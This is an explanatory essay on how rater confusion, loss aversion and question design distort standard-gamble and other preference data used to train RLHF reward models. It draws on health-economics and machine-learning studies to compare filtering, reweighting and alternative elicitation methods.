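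8. In a separate health question, she refuses to risk a 1 in 1,000 chance of death to cure mild arthritis in her hand.

Answer 1 shows that she can tell a better lottery from a worse one. Answers 3 and 4 contradict her ranking, in which the confusing answer is worth less than the vague one. Those two answers alone don't show which is wrong, but answer 6 indicates that the mistake is probably the 0.75 for the confusing answer. If it were really worth that much to her, she would have kept it instead of accepting a 60% chance.

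Ruth's answer to the chained gamble is a reason to doubt the scoring formula rather than Ruth. From answers 2 and 3, expected utility predicts (0.95 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.83, and she said 0.90. But a person who gave the same answers 2 and 3 and counted losses double would say about 0.89. Many careful people share the view behind her refusal in answer 8, and it is no reason to doubt her other answers.

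Ruth's answer to the repeated question changed from 0.95 to 0.92, which would pass any ordinary retest. But at 0.95 the step from dangerous to adequate is 19 times as large as the step from adequate to excellent, and at 0.92 it is 11.5 times as large. A developer could reasonably discard answer 4 and keep Ruth as a rater, but would still know how much she minds a dangerous answer only to within a factor of nearly two.

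## What would invalid answers do to a reward model?

A developer's estimate of how much Ruth minds a dangerous answer could be off by as much as a factor of two, and the reward model might still be good, because it learns from thousands of raters and some of their errors cancel out. Hiring more raters won't remove the other errors, which can make a chatbot more reckless or more timid than the raters want.

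### Errors that average out

The simplest way to train on gambles is regression. The reward model predicts an indifference probability for each chatbot answer, and training reduces the average squared difference between these predictions and the probabilities raters gave. Whitfill and Slocum use the same squared-error approach for willingness to pay. The mean minimizes squared error, so if three raters give the same answer 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, the model learns to predict 0.80.

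*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. Regression converges on the average utility across everything that affects the raters' replies but is hidden from the model, including who replied and what mistakes they made. Errors that are as likely to be too high as too low therefore don't shift this average, but they do increase the number of replies needed. If the typical error doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, the developer needs four times as many replies for the same precision.

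Siththaranjan and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry training instead ranks answers by their Borda count, which is how often each one beats the alternatives on average. They imagine a chatbot for college applicants that learns to leave out information about a grant for low-income students, because most of its users are well off and would rather read something else. Regression on valid gamble answers would let the poorer students' strong preference outweigh the richer students' weak one, but the poorer students' answers are valid only if they understand the gamble.

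### Errors near the ends of the scale

Errors in standard-gamble answers are rarely symmetric, because an indifference probability can't go below 0 or above 1. If a rater's true indifference probability is 0.95, their answer can be at most 0.05 too high but up to 0.95 too low.

Suppose raters value the adequate answer about paracetamol at 0.95 and a polite refusal at 0.20, with the dangerous and excellent answers as anchors. If 20% of the raters enter random numbers that average 0.50, both averages move a fifth of the way towards 0.50, so the model learns 0.86 for the adequate answer and 0.26 for the refusal. The gap between them shrinks from 0.75 to 0.60.

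Shrinkage can change which model is best because it doesn't multiply all rewards by the same number. The anchors stay at 0 and 1 by definition, so the step from adequate to excellent grows from 0.05 to 0.14. A chatbot might have to choose between the adequate answer and a more ambitious one that will turn out either excellent or dangerous. Training maximises average reward, so it favours the ambitious answer once the chance of success passes 86%. The raters who understood the question would require 95%, so the chatbot would accept nearly three times as much risk of a dangerous answer as they would.

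Real valuations are skewed in the same way as this example. *Analysis of SF-6D Health State Utility Scores* reports 992 standard-gamble valuations of 49 health states, in which the medians were higher than the means. The state with the highest average value, 0.890, had a standard deviation of 0.042, compared with 0.265 for one of the more severe states. In the English time trade-off data in *New methods for modelling EQ‐5D‐5L value sets*, five states, each with a single slight problem, all had a median of 0.95 but means between 0.85 and 0.89. A fifth of respondents answering at random around 0.50 would produce a similar pattern. But some of the low answers may have been sincere, so we can't tell from the skew alone how many people were confused.

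Confusion does more damage when it varies by topic. If 40% of raters misread gambles about medicine but only 5% misread gambles about birthday messages, the gaps between medical answers' scores shrink to 60% of their true size and the gaps between birthday messages' scores shrink to 95%. Medical answers then lose more than a third of their weight relative to birthday messages. Uneven confusion can also reverse the order of two answers. An answer worth 0.95 that 40% of raters misjudge averages 0.77, while an answer worth 0.85 that only 5% misjudge averages 0.83.

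Ordinary comparisons have a similar weakness. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) gives an example with three answers worth 2, 1 and 0. Most raters pick the better answer in every pair, but they notice the difference between the answers worth 1 and 0 much more easily than the other differences. Bradley–Terry then ranks the answer worth 1 first, even with unlimited data.

Raters' confusion may also vary over a working day. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state during annotation systematically distort the labels. Showing prompts in random order would at least keep tired raters' errors from being concentrated in one topic.

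### Refusing every risk

Now suppose that 20% of raters understand the gamble but refuse any risk of a dangerous answer, and the developer records each refusal as 1. The table compares this case with random answers. The last column combines the two, with 20% of raters refusing and another 20% answering at random.

| | True value | 20% answer at random | 20% refuse all risk | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
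| Adequate answer | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Gap | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The gap is 0.60 in either case, but the raters who refuse all risk raise both values. On a harder question, the chatbot might only be able to decline or make an attempt that will be either excellent or dangerous. Raters who weigh the odds want it to try once the chance of success passes 20%. The trained chatbot would try only once the chance passed 36%, or 42% with both problems, so it would decline many questions that these raters would want it to answer.

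More data would make the figure of 0.36 more precise but would not correct it. Loss aversion has a similar effect, even if no rater refuses to gamble. Raters who weigh losses twice as heavily as gains would give the refusal to answer a value of 0.33. A developer could easily mistake this for a well-founded preference for safety, because the raters would be consistent and agree with one another.

### When one group is more confused

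Suppose half the raters are older and half are younger. The older raters value a detailed answer at 0.80 and a brief one at 0.50, while the younger raters value them at 0.50 and 0.70. The detailed answer has the higher average value, 0.65 to 0.60.

If half of the older raters answer at random, their group's averages become 0.65 and 0.50. The gap between the two values falls from 0.30 to 0.15, so the older group's preferences count half as much as the younger group's. The brief answer now wins by 0.60 to 0.575, although just as many older people took part and the developer excluded nobody.

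Rescaling each person's answers fixes only part of this problem. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so that someone who thinks in hundreds of dollars doesn't outweigh someone who thinks in single dollars. Rescaling gamble answers in a similar way helps with raters who understand the question but avoid the ends of the scale. If a rater's true values are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 and the replies are 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, stretching the replies fivefold around 0.50 recovers the true values.

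Rescaling also stretches the answers of a rater who enters random numbers between 0.42 and 0.58, which makes the noise five times as large. It doesn't correct the confused older raters' answers if their random numbers cover the whole scale. When true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, random numbers over that range have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it leaves the gap at half its proper size. Repeating questions can distinguish raters who consistently use a narrow range from those who answer randomly within it, because the consistent raters will give similar answers the second time.

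Dividing each rater's values by their own spread can also bring back the anchor problem. Whitfill and Slocum justify this rescaling with their theorem that the scale of the rewards is arbitrary, but the theorem allows only one scale factor for all prompts. If one rater sees only medical prompts and another only birthday messages, the rescaling makes the two topics equally important. Whitfill and Slocum had five raters and used one label per training example, so the effect is small if all five saw a similar mix of prompts, but it could be large if a developer sends medical questions to doctors.

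### Dropping confused raters

Health researchers often exclude people who give bad answers, which can remove much of the sample. *Use of Bayesian methods to model the SF-6D health state preference based data* uses a British standard-gamble study that interviewed 836 people, who were representative of the population in age, education and social class. The researchers excluded 130 who didn't value the worst state, 9 who left out two or more states and 86 who gave all their states the same value. The remaining 611 may no longer have been representative. *Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* based its main regression on 525 of 2,001 online respondents.

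The number of people a developer loses depends heavily on the rule for excluding invalid answers. In the Chinese interviews that Yang and colleagues analysed, excluding everyone with an inconsistency would remove 573 of 1,296 people, while excluding only the severely inconsistent would remove 74. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease*, a time trade-off study, tried seven alternative rules. The average values kept the same logical order under all of them, but their size changed. This is a problem for developers who use standard gambles, because if they needed only the order, they could have used ordinary comparisons.

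Groups who find the question hard lose influence over the reward model whether the developer excludes or keeps their random answers. For example, imagine that 200 of 1,000 raters are over 65, and that half of the older raters and a tenth of the younger ones answer at random. A perfect filter would leave 100 older and 720 younger raters, cutting the older share from 20% to 12%. If the developer keeps everyone, only those same 820 raters contribute information about preferences, so the older group's influence is still 12%. Keeping the random answers makes the sample look representative and pulls every value towards 0.50, but it doesn't resolve the worry that these groups are being silenced.

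The developer can restore the balance by counting each remaining older rater twice and each remaining younger one 1.11 times. In this example, the weighting reduces precision only slightly, by about as much as losing another 44 raters would. The weighting works only if the older people who understood the gamble want the same things as those who didn't. This is doubtful, since those who understood it are probably more numerate and better educated, and may well be healthier.

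A real filter that excludes people for contradicting themselves once will also remove many who understood the question. If older raters make more slips, it will remove more older raters and reduce their influence further. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts the approaches to filtering in two early RLHF projects from 2022, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Anthropic banned a few people for very poor data but didn't select workers by how much they agreed.

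### Alternatives to dropping

Down-weighting unreliable annotators is less drastic than filtering them out. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose simulated filter reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts, suggest multiplying each annotator's part of the training loss by a reliability score, which could be the average of several consistency tests or the worst result among them. This limits the harm from careless annotators, but it penalises partly confused ones twice. If half of an annotator's answers are random, their preferences already count half as much as they should, and a reliability weight of 0.5 reduces their influence to about a quarter.

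A developer can instead model the error. If a share e of the replies are random and average 0.50, the true average is

true value = (observed average − 0.5e) / (1 − e)

With e = 0.2, the correction turns an observed 0.86 back into 0.95. But a developer who estimated e at 0.1 would get 0.90, which would make the step from dangerous to adequate 9 times the step from adequate to excellent instead of 19 times. The correction also magnifies sampling error. If half of a group's replies are random, it doubles the error, so the developer needs four times as many replies to compensate. Estimating e for a whole group is realistic, but estimating it for each person would take many repeated questions.

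Some odd answers contain partial information. *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, which reports the English value set, excluded 84 people but kept another 150 who had valued more than one state at exactly 0. It treated those zeros as "0 or lower", assuming that these people were unwilling to go below 0. Similarly, if a rater in a standard gamble refuses the smallest risk on a coarse list, the answer could be treated as "at least 0.90". That interpretation would be wrong for someone who refuses all risk on principle.

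None of these methods can recover the preferences of a person whose answers are pure guesswork. They substitute the preferences of other people, usually the more numerate members of the same group. Only asking the person again in another format adds information about what that person wants. A rater who can't answer a gamble may still be able to say which of two responses is better. The developer could use that judgment for the direction of the preference, but its strength would still have to come from other people's answers.

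Asking raters to confirm their original answer is unlikely to be enough. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 online participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained some of their choices. On 200 occasions, the page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected only 9% of the time, and some praised details of the response they had rejected.

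### Experiments with noisy labels

Several recent experiments show how bad labels affect reward models, although none used gambles. The closest is in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, which trained an eight-billion-parameter reward model on comparisons graded on seven levels, from much worse to much better. It replaced some of the labels with random ones and measured how often the model scored the better of two responses higher on RewardBench, a standard test.

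| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.532 |

The model still ranked responses fairly well when half of its labels were meaningless. A second test moved labels by one level, up or down with equal probability. Even when it moved every label, the RewardBench score was 0.846, about the same as with clean data. This noise is symmetric, although the paper calls it "systematic", so the result fits the theory that such errors average out. The experiment didn't test errors in one direction, which loss aversion would produce. RewardBench also checks only the order of two responses, so it could miss shrinking gaps between their scores, which matter most for gambles.

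Another experiment by Wu suggests this danger is real. Wu swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some pairs in ordinary pairwise data. Swapping about 16% of labels halved the average score gap for a small model, and swapping about 33% did so for a larger one. Yet swapping 10% lowered the small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The score gap can shrink while accuracy barely changes because, with 10% of labels swapped, a response that should win 99% of comparisons still wins 89%. It still ranks first, but its Bradley–Terry lead falls from 4.6 points to 2.1.

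The swapped labels also affected which responses the reward models chose. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had the reward models pick the best. A model trained with half its labels swapped made picks no better than random ones, as judged by a model trained on the original labels, even though the scores it gave its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu also found that swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. The result for close pairs overstates the danger from confused raters, who would get about half of those pairs right by luck.

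Modelling each annotator's reliability brings modest gains. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) used votes from several annotators on each pair of responses. Its method alternates between estimating the right verdict for each pair and estimating how often each annotator reaches it. It then gives less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With one model and DPO training, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The win rate rose in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and training method, but only four of those gains were statistically significant.

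Discarding the pairs that annotators felt least confident about took less effort and achieved about half of the 2.9-point gain, raising the win rate to 45.2%. Huang and colleagues also found that most of the very low reliability scores belonged to people who had labelled few examples, so a developer who banned the lowest scorers would mainly ban newcomers. A bigger obstacle to using this method with gambles is that it assumes each pair has one true preference, so older raters who sincerely value an answer more than the majority does would look unreliable.

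Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used scores for single responses, which are closer to gamble answers than pairwise votes are. They converted the scores to "high" or "low" labels and deliberately flipped some. Their method ignores labels that conflict with those of similar responses. It reduced the mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and also beat ordinary training on two other datasets.

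This method should work well against scattered guesses. But if most raters are loss-averse, their answers to similar prompts will all be too high, and the filter will not flag them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when noise looks like a systematic pattern. In a mixed group, the filter could even discard the few raters who weighed the odds correctly, because their answers would differ from the majority's.

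## Would a redesigned gamble, or a different question, give better data?

Filters and corrections only work on answers that raters have already given. A developer could instead try to get better answers by presenting the gamble differently or asking another question. Health researchers have tested several redesigns, and people found some of them easier to use. But most of these experiments only compared answers between versions, so they can show that the design affects answers but not which version's answers are closer to what people want.

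### Pictures and frequencies

A common suggestion is to replace "a 10% risk of death" with "10 out of 100 people die" and to draw the hundred people. *Biased risk perception in health state utility measurement*, by Abellán Perpiñán, Martínez Pérez and Pinto Prades, used drawings of this kind with 200 economics students in Spain. Half the students saw every risk as a number out of 100, and the other half as a number out of 1,000. The two versions describe the same risks, so they should give the same values.

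| Health state | Average value, out of 100 | Average value, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Some problems with walking and self-care | 0.790 | 0.902 |
| Some problems with usual activities, pain and anxiety | 0.796 | 0.880 |
| Some problems of all five kinds | 0.575 | 0.673 |
| The same, but unable to wash or dress | 0.393 | 0.481 |

In the first row, students who saw risks out of 100 accepted an average of 21 deaths in 100 for a chance of full health. Those who saw risks out of 1,000 accepted 98 in 1,000, less than half the risk. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues think people react to the number of deaths and neglect the total, so 210 deaths in 1,000 sounds worse than 21 in 100. Psychologists had seen the same habit with prizes. In one experiment, people often chose to draw from a bowl with 9 winning jelly beans in 100 over one with 1 in 10.

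The difference appeared even though the researchers gave students a practice question a week in advance, asked them to explain their answers, and explained the task again to anyone who seemed unsure. The corrections based on prospect theory can't remove it, because they give 10 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 the same weight. Both groups' averages put the health states in a logical order, so checking those averages for contradictions would not have flagged either version.

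The experiment had no group that saw percentages, so it doesn't show whether drawings and frequencies are an improvement. *The impact of visual elements on rational decision making*, a thesis from Coventry University, reports that interactive graphics made people's choices between lotteries more consistent, including those of people with low numeracy scores. Greater consistency is better evidence than a report that the task felt easier, but the Spanish results suggest that even a well-drawn gamble can give values that depend on the drawing.

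### Words instead of numbers

*Using Qualitative Terms in the Standard Gamble* (LaJoie, Gohmann and colleagues, 2006) tested replacing the gamble's percentages with words. Business students valued throat cancer twice, once using percentages and once using eight terms ranging from "always" to "never", including "likely" and "possible". Afterwards they said what number each term meant to them, and the researchers used those numbers to calculate a utility.

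The average value was 0.81 with percentages and 0.68 with words. The correlation between a student's two answers was only 0.41, so answers to one version accounted for about 17% of the variation in answers to the other. Most of the known biases in standard gambles push values up, so the lower average could be more accurate, but we can't tell because the pilot study had no independent measure of the students' preferences.

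The gap between the two answers was unrelated to students' numeracy, which gives no sign that words help less numerate people. But the students answered nearly 80% of the numeracy questions correctly, so the sample probably included few such people.

The developer also has to convert the words into numbers to calculate the score. If a rater switches to the lottery at "likely", the developer has to find out whether that rater means 70% or 90%, and less numerate raters may struggle to say. Eight terms also make a coarse scale, with nothing between "extremely likely" and "always", where the cautious rater's value of 0.98 for the adequate paracetamol answer would fall.

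### The order of the odds

The order in which the odds are presented can change the switching point. In *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*, Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) randomly assigned healthy volunteers to one of two computer programs that differed only in whether they lowered the odds step by step (titration) or alternated between high and low odds (ping-pong). Titration gave average values 0.10 to 0.15 higher for two conditions caused by Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder.

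A difference of that size matters a lot near the top of the scale. If an adequate chatbot answer scores 0.80 with a ping-pong search, it could score 0.90 or 0.95 with titration. The step from dangerous to adequate would then be 9 or 19 times as large as the step from adequate to excellent, instead of 4 times.

Lenert and colleagues found a similar gap with the time trade-off, which involves no lottery, so people's difficulties with probability can't be the whole explanation. The gap persisted when the volunteers repeated the questions in the second and third weeks, so familiarity with the task didn't remove it. The researchers suggest that the search may partly create the values it is meant to find. Ordinary mistakes could also contribute, since they tend to raise the values from a downward search.

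Brazier and Dolan (2005), in *Evidence of preference construction in a comparison of variants*, compared two versions of the gamble for comfort and consistency. They recruited 58 people at a British medical school. In the ping-pong version, an interviewer showed the odds on a board with a pie chart. In the titration version, people marked a printed list of odds themselves with ticks and crosses. About 88% said they fully understood the board, compared with 74% for the list, and people also rated the board as easier.

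The answers were no more logical, however. In three pairs of health states, one state was clearly better than the other. Each version's averages put one of these pairs in the wrong order, though by less than 0.01. For the four states that people valued first, the list gave averages 0.04 to 0.14 higher than the board. For the three states that followed, after everyone had switched versions, the gap almost disappeared. Brazier and Dolan think people's answers on the second version stayed close to what they remembered from the first.

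Participants also refused to take any risk more often with the list (25 of 203 valuations) than with the board (6 of 203). Fewer refusals may not mean better data, since the list could overstate refusals or the board could understate them. One participant said that the board encouraged risk-taking, and another that the alternating odds "yo-yo" you around. Brazier and Dolan also mention an earlier comparison in which the printed list gave more consistent and reliable data than an interview with props, although those props were different.

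Many apparent refusals seem to depend on the format. In *Utility Elicitation Using Single-Item Questions Compared with a Computerized Interview* (2001), more than 90% of the people who gave their health state a value of 1 on a single question gave it a lower value when a computer searched for their switching point. Random variation explains part of this, because someone who starts at 1 can only stay there or go down, but it doesn't explain why the average for the whole sample fell from 0.90 to 0.80. A developer who treats every value of 1 as a principled refusal would probably misclassify many people who would accept a small risk if offered one.

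No search order is known to be neutral, so as a precaution a developer could randomly assign half of the raters to start at high odds and half at low odds. The two biases would cancel in the average only if they were equally large, but random assignment would help the developer avoid mistaking an effect of search order for a difference between topics or groups of people.

### A gamble with no sure outcome

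A more radical redesign avoids probability weighting by keeping the odds fixed. Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, call it the tradeoff method. Suppose a coin toss decides which prize a person receives, and the person finds these two lotteries equally attractive:

- £100 on heads, £50 on tails
- £180 on heads, £20 on tails

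The extra £80 on heads exactly makes up for the £30 lost on tails. The interviewer now changes the first lottery's heads prize to £180 and asks what the second lottery's heads prize would have to be. The person says £290. If w is the weight that this person gives to heads and v the weight given to tails, the two answers imply

w × (u(180) − u(100)) = v × (u(50) − u(20)) = w × (u(290) − u(180))

The weight w cancels, so the step from £100 to £180 is worth as much to this person as the step from £180 to £290, however much they distort the odds. Both options are gambles, which also removes the sure outcome that people seem to treat as already theirs.

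Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that their method usually takes a few more questions and somewhat more complicated lotteries, which is a drawback if many raters already struggle with the simple version. A bigger obstacle with chatbots is that the method needs an outcome the interviewer can adjust in small amounts, such as money or years of life. Nobody can improve an answer about paracetamol in small steps to find the point where a rater is indifferent.

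### Training the raters

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people fit the assumptions of the training algorithm, rather than adapting the question to people as the redesigns so far do. Participants first learned the scoring rules of a game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid: a small penalty for each move, a small reward for each coin, and a large reward for reaching the destination. They then watched pairs of short paths taken by the vehicle and said which they preferred.

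Algorithms that learn from such preferences must assume something about how people form them. One theory is that people compare the points collected along each path. Another is that they compare each path's regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones. The two theories make different predictions about a path where a vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination.

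In one experiment with ten people per group, participants learned to calculate either points or regret and practised with feedback. Their preferences fitted the theory they had learned significantly better than an untrained group's did. When other participants had the same training and then judged paths in an unfamiliar space game, only the training on points carried over. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game exhausted people.

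Rewording the question had smaller effects. With nine people in each group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards the theory about points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. In a version of the game with random events, one question was designed to steer people towards a third theory, based on expected results, but it moved them significantly towards regret. A developer who rewrites a gamble could easily cause a similar unintended shift and, without a control group, never notice it.

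Judging whether this is better measurement requires a standard other than the participants' answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had taught everyone the true scoring, so they could check whether an algorithm recovered it from the preferences. In most of their experiments, the algorithm did better with data from trained participants or reworded questions. But when people were trained to compare points, their preferences fitted the theory better and the resulting reward functions performed worse than those from untrained people. A closer fit to a theory is therefore not enough to make data more useful.

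Nobody knows the true values of chatbot answers, so a developer can't run the same check. A developer can, however, teach raters what the question means without teaching them how to answer it. Explaining that a 90% chance means 90 excellent answers in 100 conversations helps raters understand the choice. Telling them to take the lottery whenever its average value is higher gives them a rule for choosing. Raters who follow that rule will give consistent direct and chained values because the rule produces them, and the data won't show any sincere dislike of risk.

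Even well-meant examples may influence the answers of raters who have no settled view. A developer could test for this by training one group with examples about medicine and another with examples about birthday messages, then asking both to value the same paracetamol answer. If the values differ, the training has influenced more than the raters' understanding.

### Rating scales

If the gamble is hard to fix, the developer can ask a different type of question. The table compares the main options, all of which researchers have used in some form.

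| Method | Comprehension | Meaning of the distances | Comparable across prompts? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Difficult for many people | Utility, if expected utility theory holds | Only with shared anchors | Several choices for each value |
| Rating scale | Easy | Depends on how each person uses the scale | Not reliably | Low |
| Willingness to pay | Familiar unit, unfamiliar purchase | Money, if each extra dollar matters equally | Yes, for a single rater | Slightly more than a simple pick |
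| "Slightly" or "much" better | Easy | Order only | Not reliably | Very low |
| Agreement between annotators | No extra question | Consensus, not importance | Partly | Several people for each comparison |

Rating scales are the easiest format to understand. The least numerate women in Woloshin and colleagues' study could use one to describe their health, even though their gamble answers were close to useless. It is less clear what the ratings mean. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006) point out in *It must be awful for them* that people have to interpret the scale as well as judge the condition, and that their interpretations vary between populations and tasks. Patients and people without a condition often rate it very differently, and we can't be sure how much of the difference reflects different views of the condition.

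A score of 80 for a chatbot answer has the same problem, because one rater may use it to mean "nearly perfect" and another "good enough". A rater who scores each prompt separately will also tend to put both the best birthday message and the best medical answer near 100, so the anchor problem remains even without a gamble. Whitfill and Slocum reject simple five-point scales for a related reason, which is that a score of 5 isn't necessarily worth five times a score of 1.

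### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum preferred to ask raters for the most they would pay to get the better of two answers instead of the worse one, because money puts different prompts on the same scale. A rater who would pay $50 to replace a dangerous dose with a safe one, and $1 to replace a clumsy birthday message with a charming one, has said that the first improvement matters 50 times as much. According to Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, comparisons lack this information. Raters also don't have to think about probabilities.

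They collected more than 25,000 judgements, and the labelers reported that naming an amount added roughly 6–10% to the time each comparison took, a figure the researchers call anecdotal. The amounts in the printed examples look sensible. One comparison received 6.34 because one response explained common data structures and the other contained only an error message. Another received 0.13 because both responses correctly explained what a nuclear family is, and one was just more formal and informative.

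The best evidence comes from an experiment with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts. For each prompt, labelers picked the better answer and named an amount. They then said which model they preferred overall. An algorithm that used the amounts chose a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for an algorithm that used only the picks.

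The two algorithms chose different models in 48 of those cases, which account for the whole difference. The published percentages imply that labelers preferred the model chosen with the amounts in 32 cases, preferred the other model in 4, and were indifferent in 12. This is strong evidence that the amounts contain information about importance that the picks don't.

The result is weaker evidence that the amounts are valid, because the same people supplied both the amounts and the final verdicts, and they could have reached a verdict by adding up their amounts. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded this one after it looked promising, which makes a favorable result more likely. A stricter test would be to collect the verdicts weeks later, or to let the labelers use both models before choosing.

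Training chatbots on the data produced more mixed gains. The table compares DPO, which uses only people's choices, with a version trained to match the amounts.

| Measure | Picks only | Amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the response labelers preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, giving more weight to comparisons with larger amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
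| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, the second model gives up some style to do better where more is at stake. But the differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum don't report margins of error for them. They also ran a simulation in which an existing reward model supplied perfectly accurate amounts, and the average reward was 50% higher than with picks alone. That shows how much precise cardinal data could help, but human raters won't supply amounts of that quality.

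Willingness to pay also has problems. Five dollars means more to a poor rater than to a rich one, and dividing by each rater's typical amount only partly corrects for that. Nobody in the study actually paid. Whitfill and Slocum cite research suggesting that real and hypothetical payments don't differ greatly, but most of it concerns goods people can buy, and few people have ever bought a single chatbot answer. *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect* (Morrison, 2000) notes that inconsistent answers are so common in one type of willingness-to-pay survey that some economists have proposed replacing it with standard gambles.

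The dataset also comes from only five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labeling experience. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of comparisons that more than one of them judged. Some labelers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. Whitfill and Slocum report no analysis by age or numeracy, and five people would be far too few for one. Naming a price is probably easier than naming an indifference probability, but their data can't show whether less numerate or older raters do it well.

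### Labels for strong and weak preferences

The easiest option is to ask whether the chosen answer is slightly or clearly better. There is some evidence that people can report this sensibly. In *Beyond choice*, Butler, Isoni and colleagues (2013) asked people how strongly they preferred one lottery to another, and the answers mostly moved in the expected direction when the lotteries changed.

It is less certain whether such labels improve a reward model. *ResponseRank* describes an experiment with MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and marked each preference as slight or clear. The method sorts each annotator's comparisons by strength and trains the reward model to put larger score gaps on the stronger ones. It never compares one person's "clear" with another's, so it avoids part of the problem of scale. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the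 model trained this way scored 0.6 percentage points higher than one trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.414).

Using agreement among the four annotators of each comparison added 3.0 points instead, and matched the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer comparisons. Response time did poorly. Researchers had hoped it would reveal strong preferences, because people make easy choices faster, but the annotators also had to explain and classify their choices, so the recorded times may have depended little on how hard the choice was.

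RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model scores the better response higher, so an improvement there shows that agreement helps the model rank responses correctly. It doesn't show that agreement measures importance, because people can agree unanimously about a trivial spelling mistake. The stated labels may also be worth testing again, since a scale with only two levels lets the method sort the data into only two groups.

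Strength labels seem to provide some information about reliability. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), an October study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared responses to their own past questions. Ten repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices.

| First answer | Preferred the same response again |
|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
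| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers judged the slight preferences too unreliable and tested their models only on the strong ones. But with so few comparisons, a gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in six even if the two kinds of label were equally reliable. The overall figure of 68% agreement is more informative. If people could only choose one response or the other, we would expect that figure from someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time. Even plain comparisons, the easiest question available, are therefore quite noisy, and gambles shouldn't have to be perfectly repeatable to be as useful. The researchers didn't ask any of the ten people to repeat a gamble, so we can't tell from this study which question is noisier.

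### Choices or written descriptions

Since AI systems can read, a developer might skip all of these questions and ask people to describe what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested this approach with choices between money lotteries. Each participant made 13 choices and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, received only the choices, and another received only the instructions. Both then predicted 13 new choices by the same person.

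The agent that saw the person's choices was right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the agent that saw their written instructions and 65% for an agent with no information about them. The advantage of choices over instructions is statistically clear among the 267 participants, but it is less than half an extra correct answer per 13 questions. An agent that saw two well-selected choices did as well as the one that saw the written instructions.

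People seem to have had trouble mainly with putting their preferences into words. When Claude wrote the instructions itself after seeing a person's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. People wrote more about the "highest" prize and the "chance" of winning, while Claude wrote more about "expected value". Choices had the largest advantage for people who often broke the rules of expected utility, perhaps because their preferences take more explaining.

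This is modestly good news for lottery questions, since people's choices reveal something they can't easily describe. But these choices revealed attitudes to risk when the prizes' sizes were obvious, and the agents had to predict more choices of the same kind. A standard gamble on chatbot answers has to reveal how much the outcomes themselves are worth. Ellis and Huang excluded people who failed a comprehension quiz, so the results don't show how well either approach works for the raters who find lotteries most confusing. They also removed six people whose instructions were uninformative, which probably made written descriptions look slightly better than they are.

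Participants were poor judges of which approach suited them. Before seeing any results, they chose which agent should act for them. Among those for whom one agent was more accurate, only 56% had picked it, which isn't clearly better than chance. A developer therefore probably can't find out which type of question gives the most accurate data by asking raters which type they find most natural.
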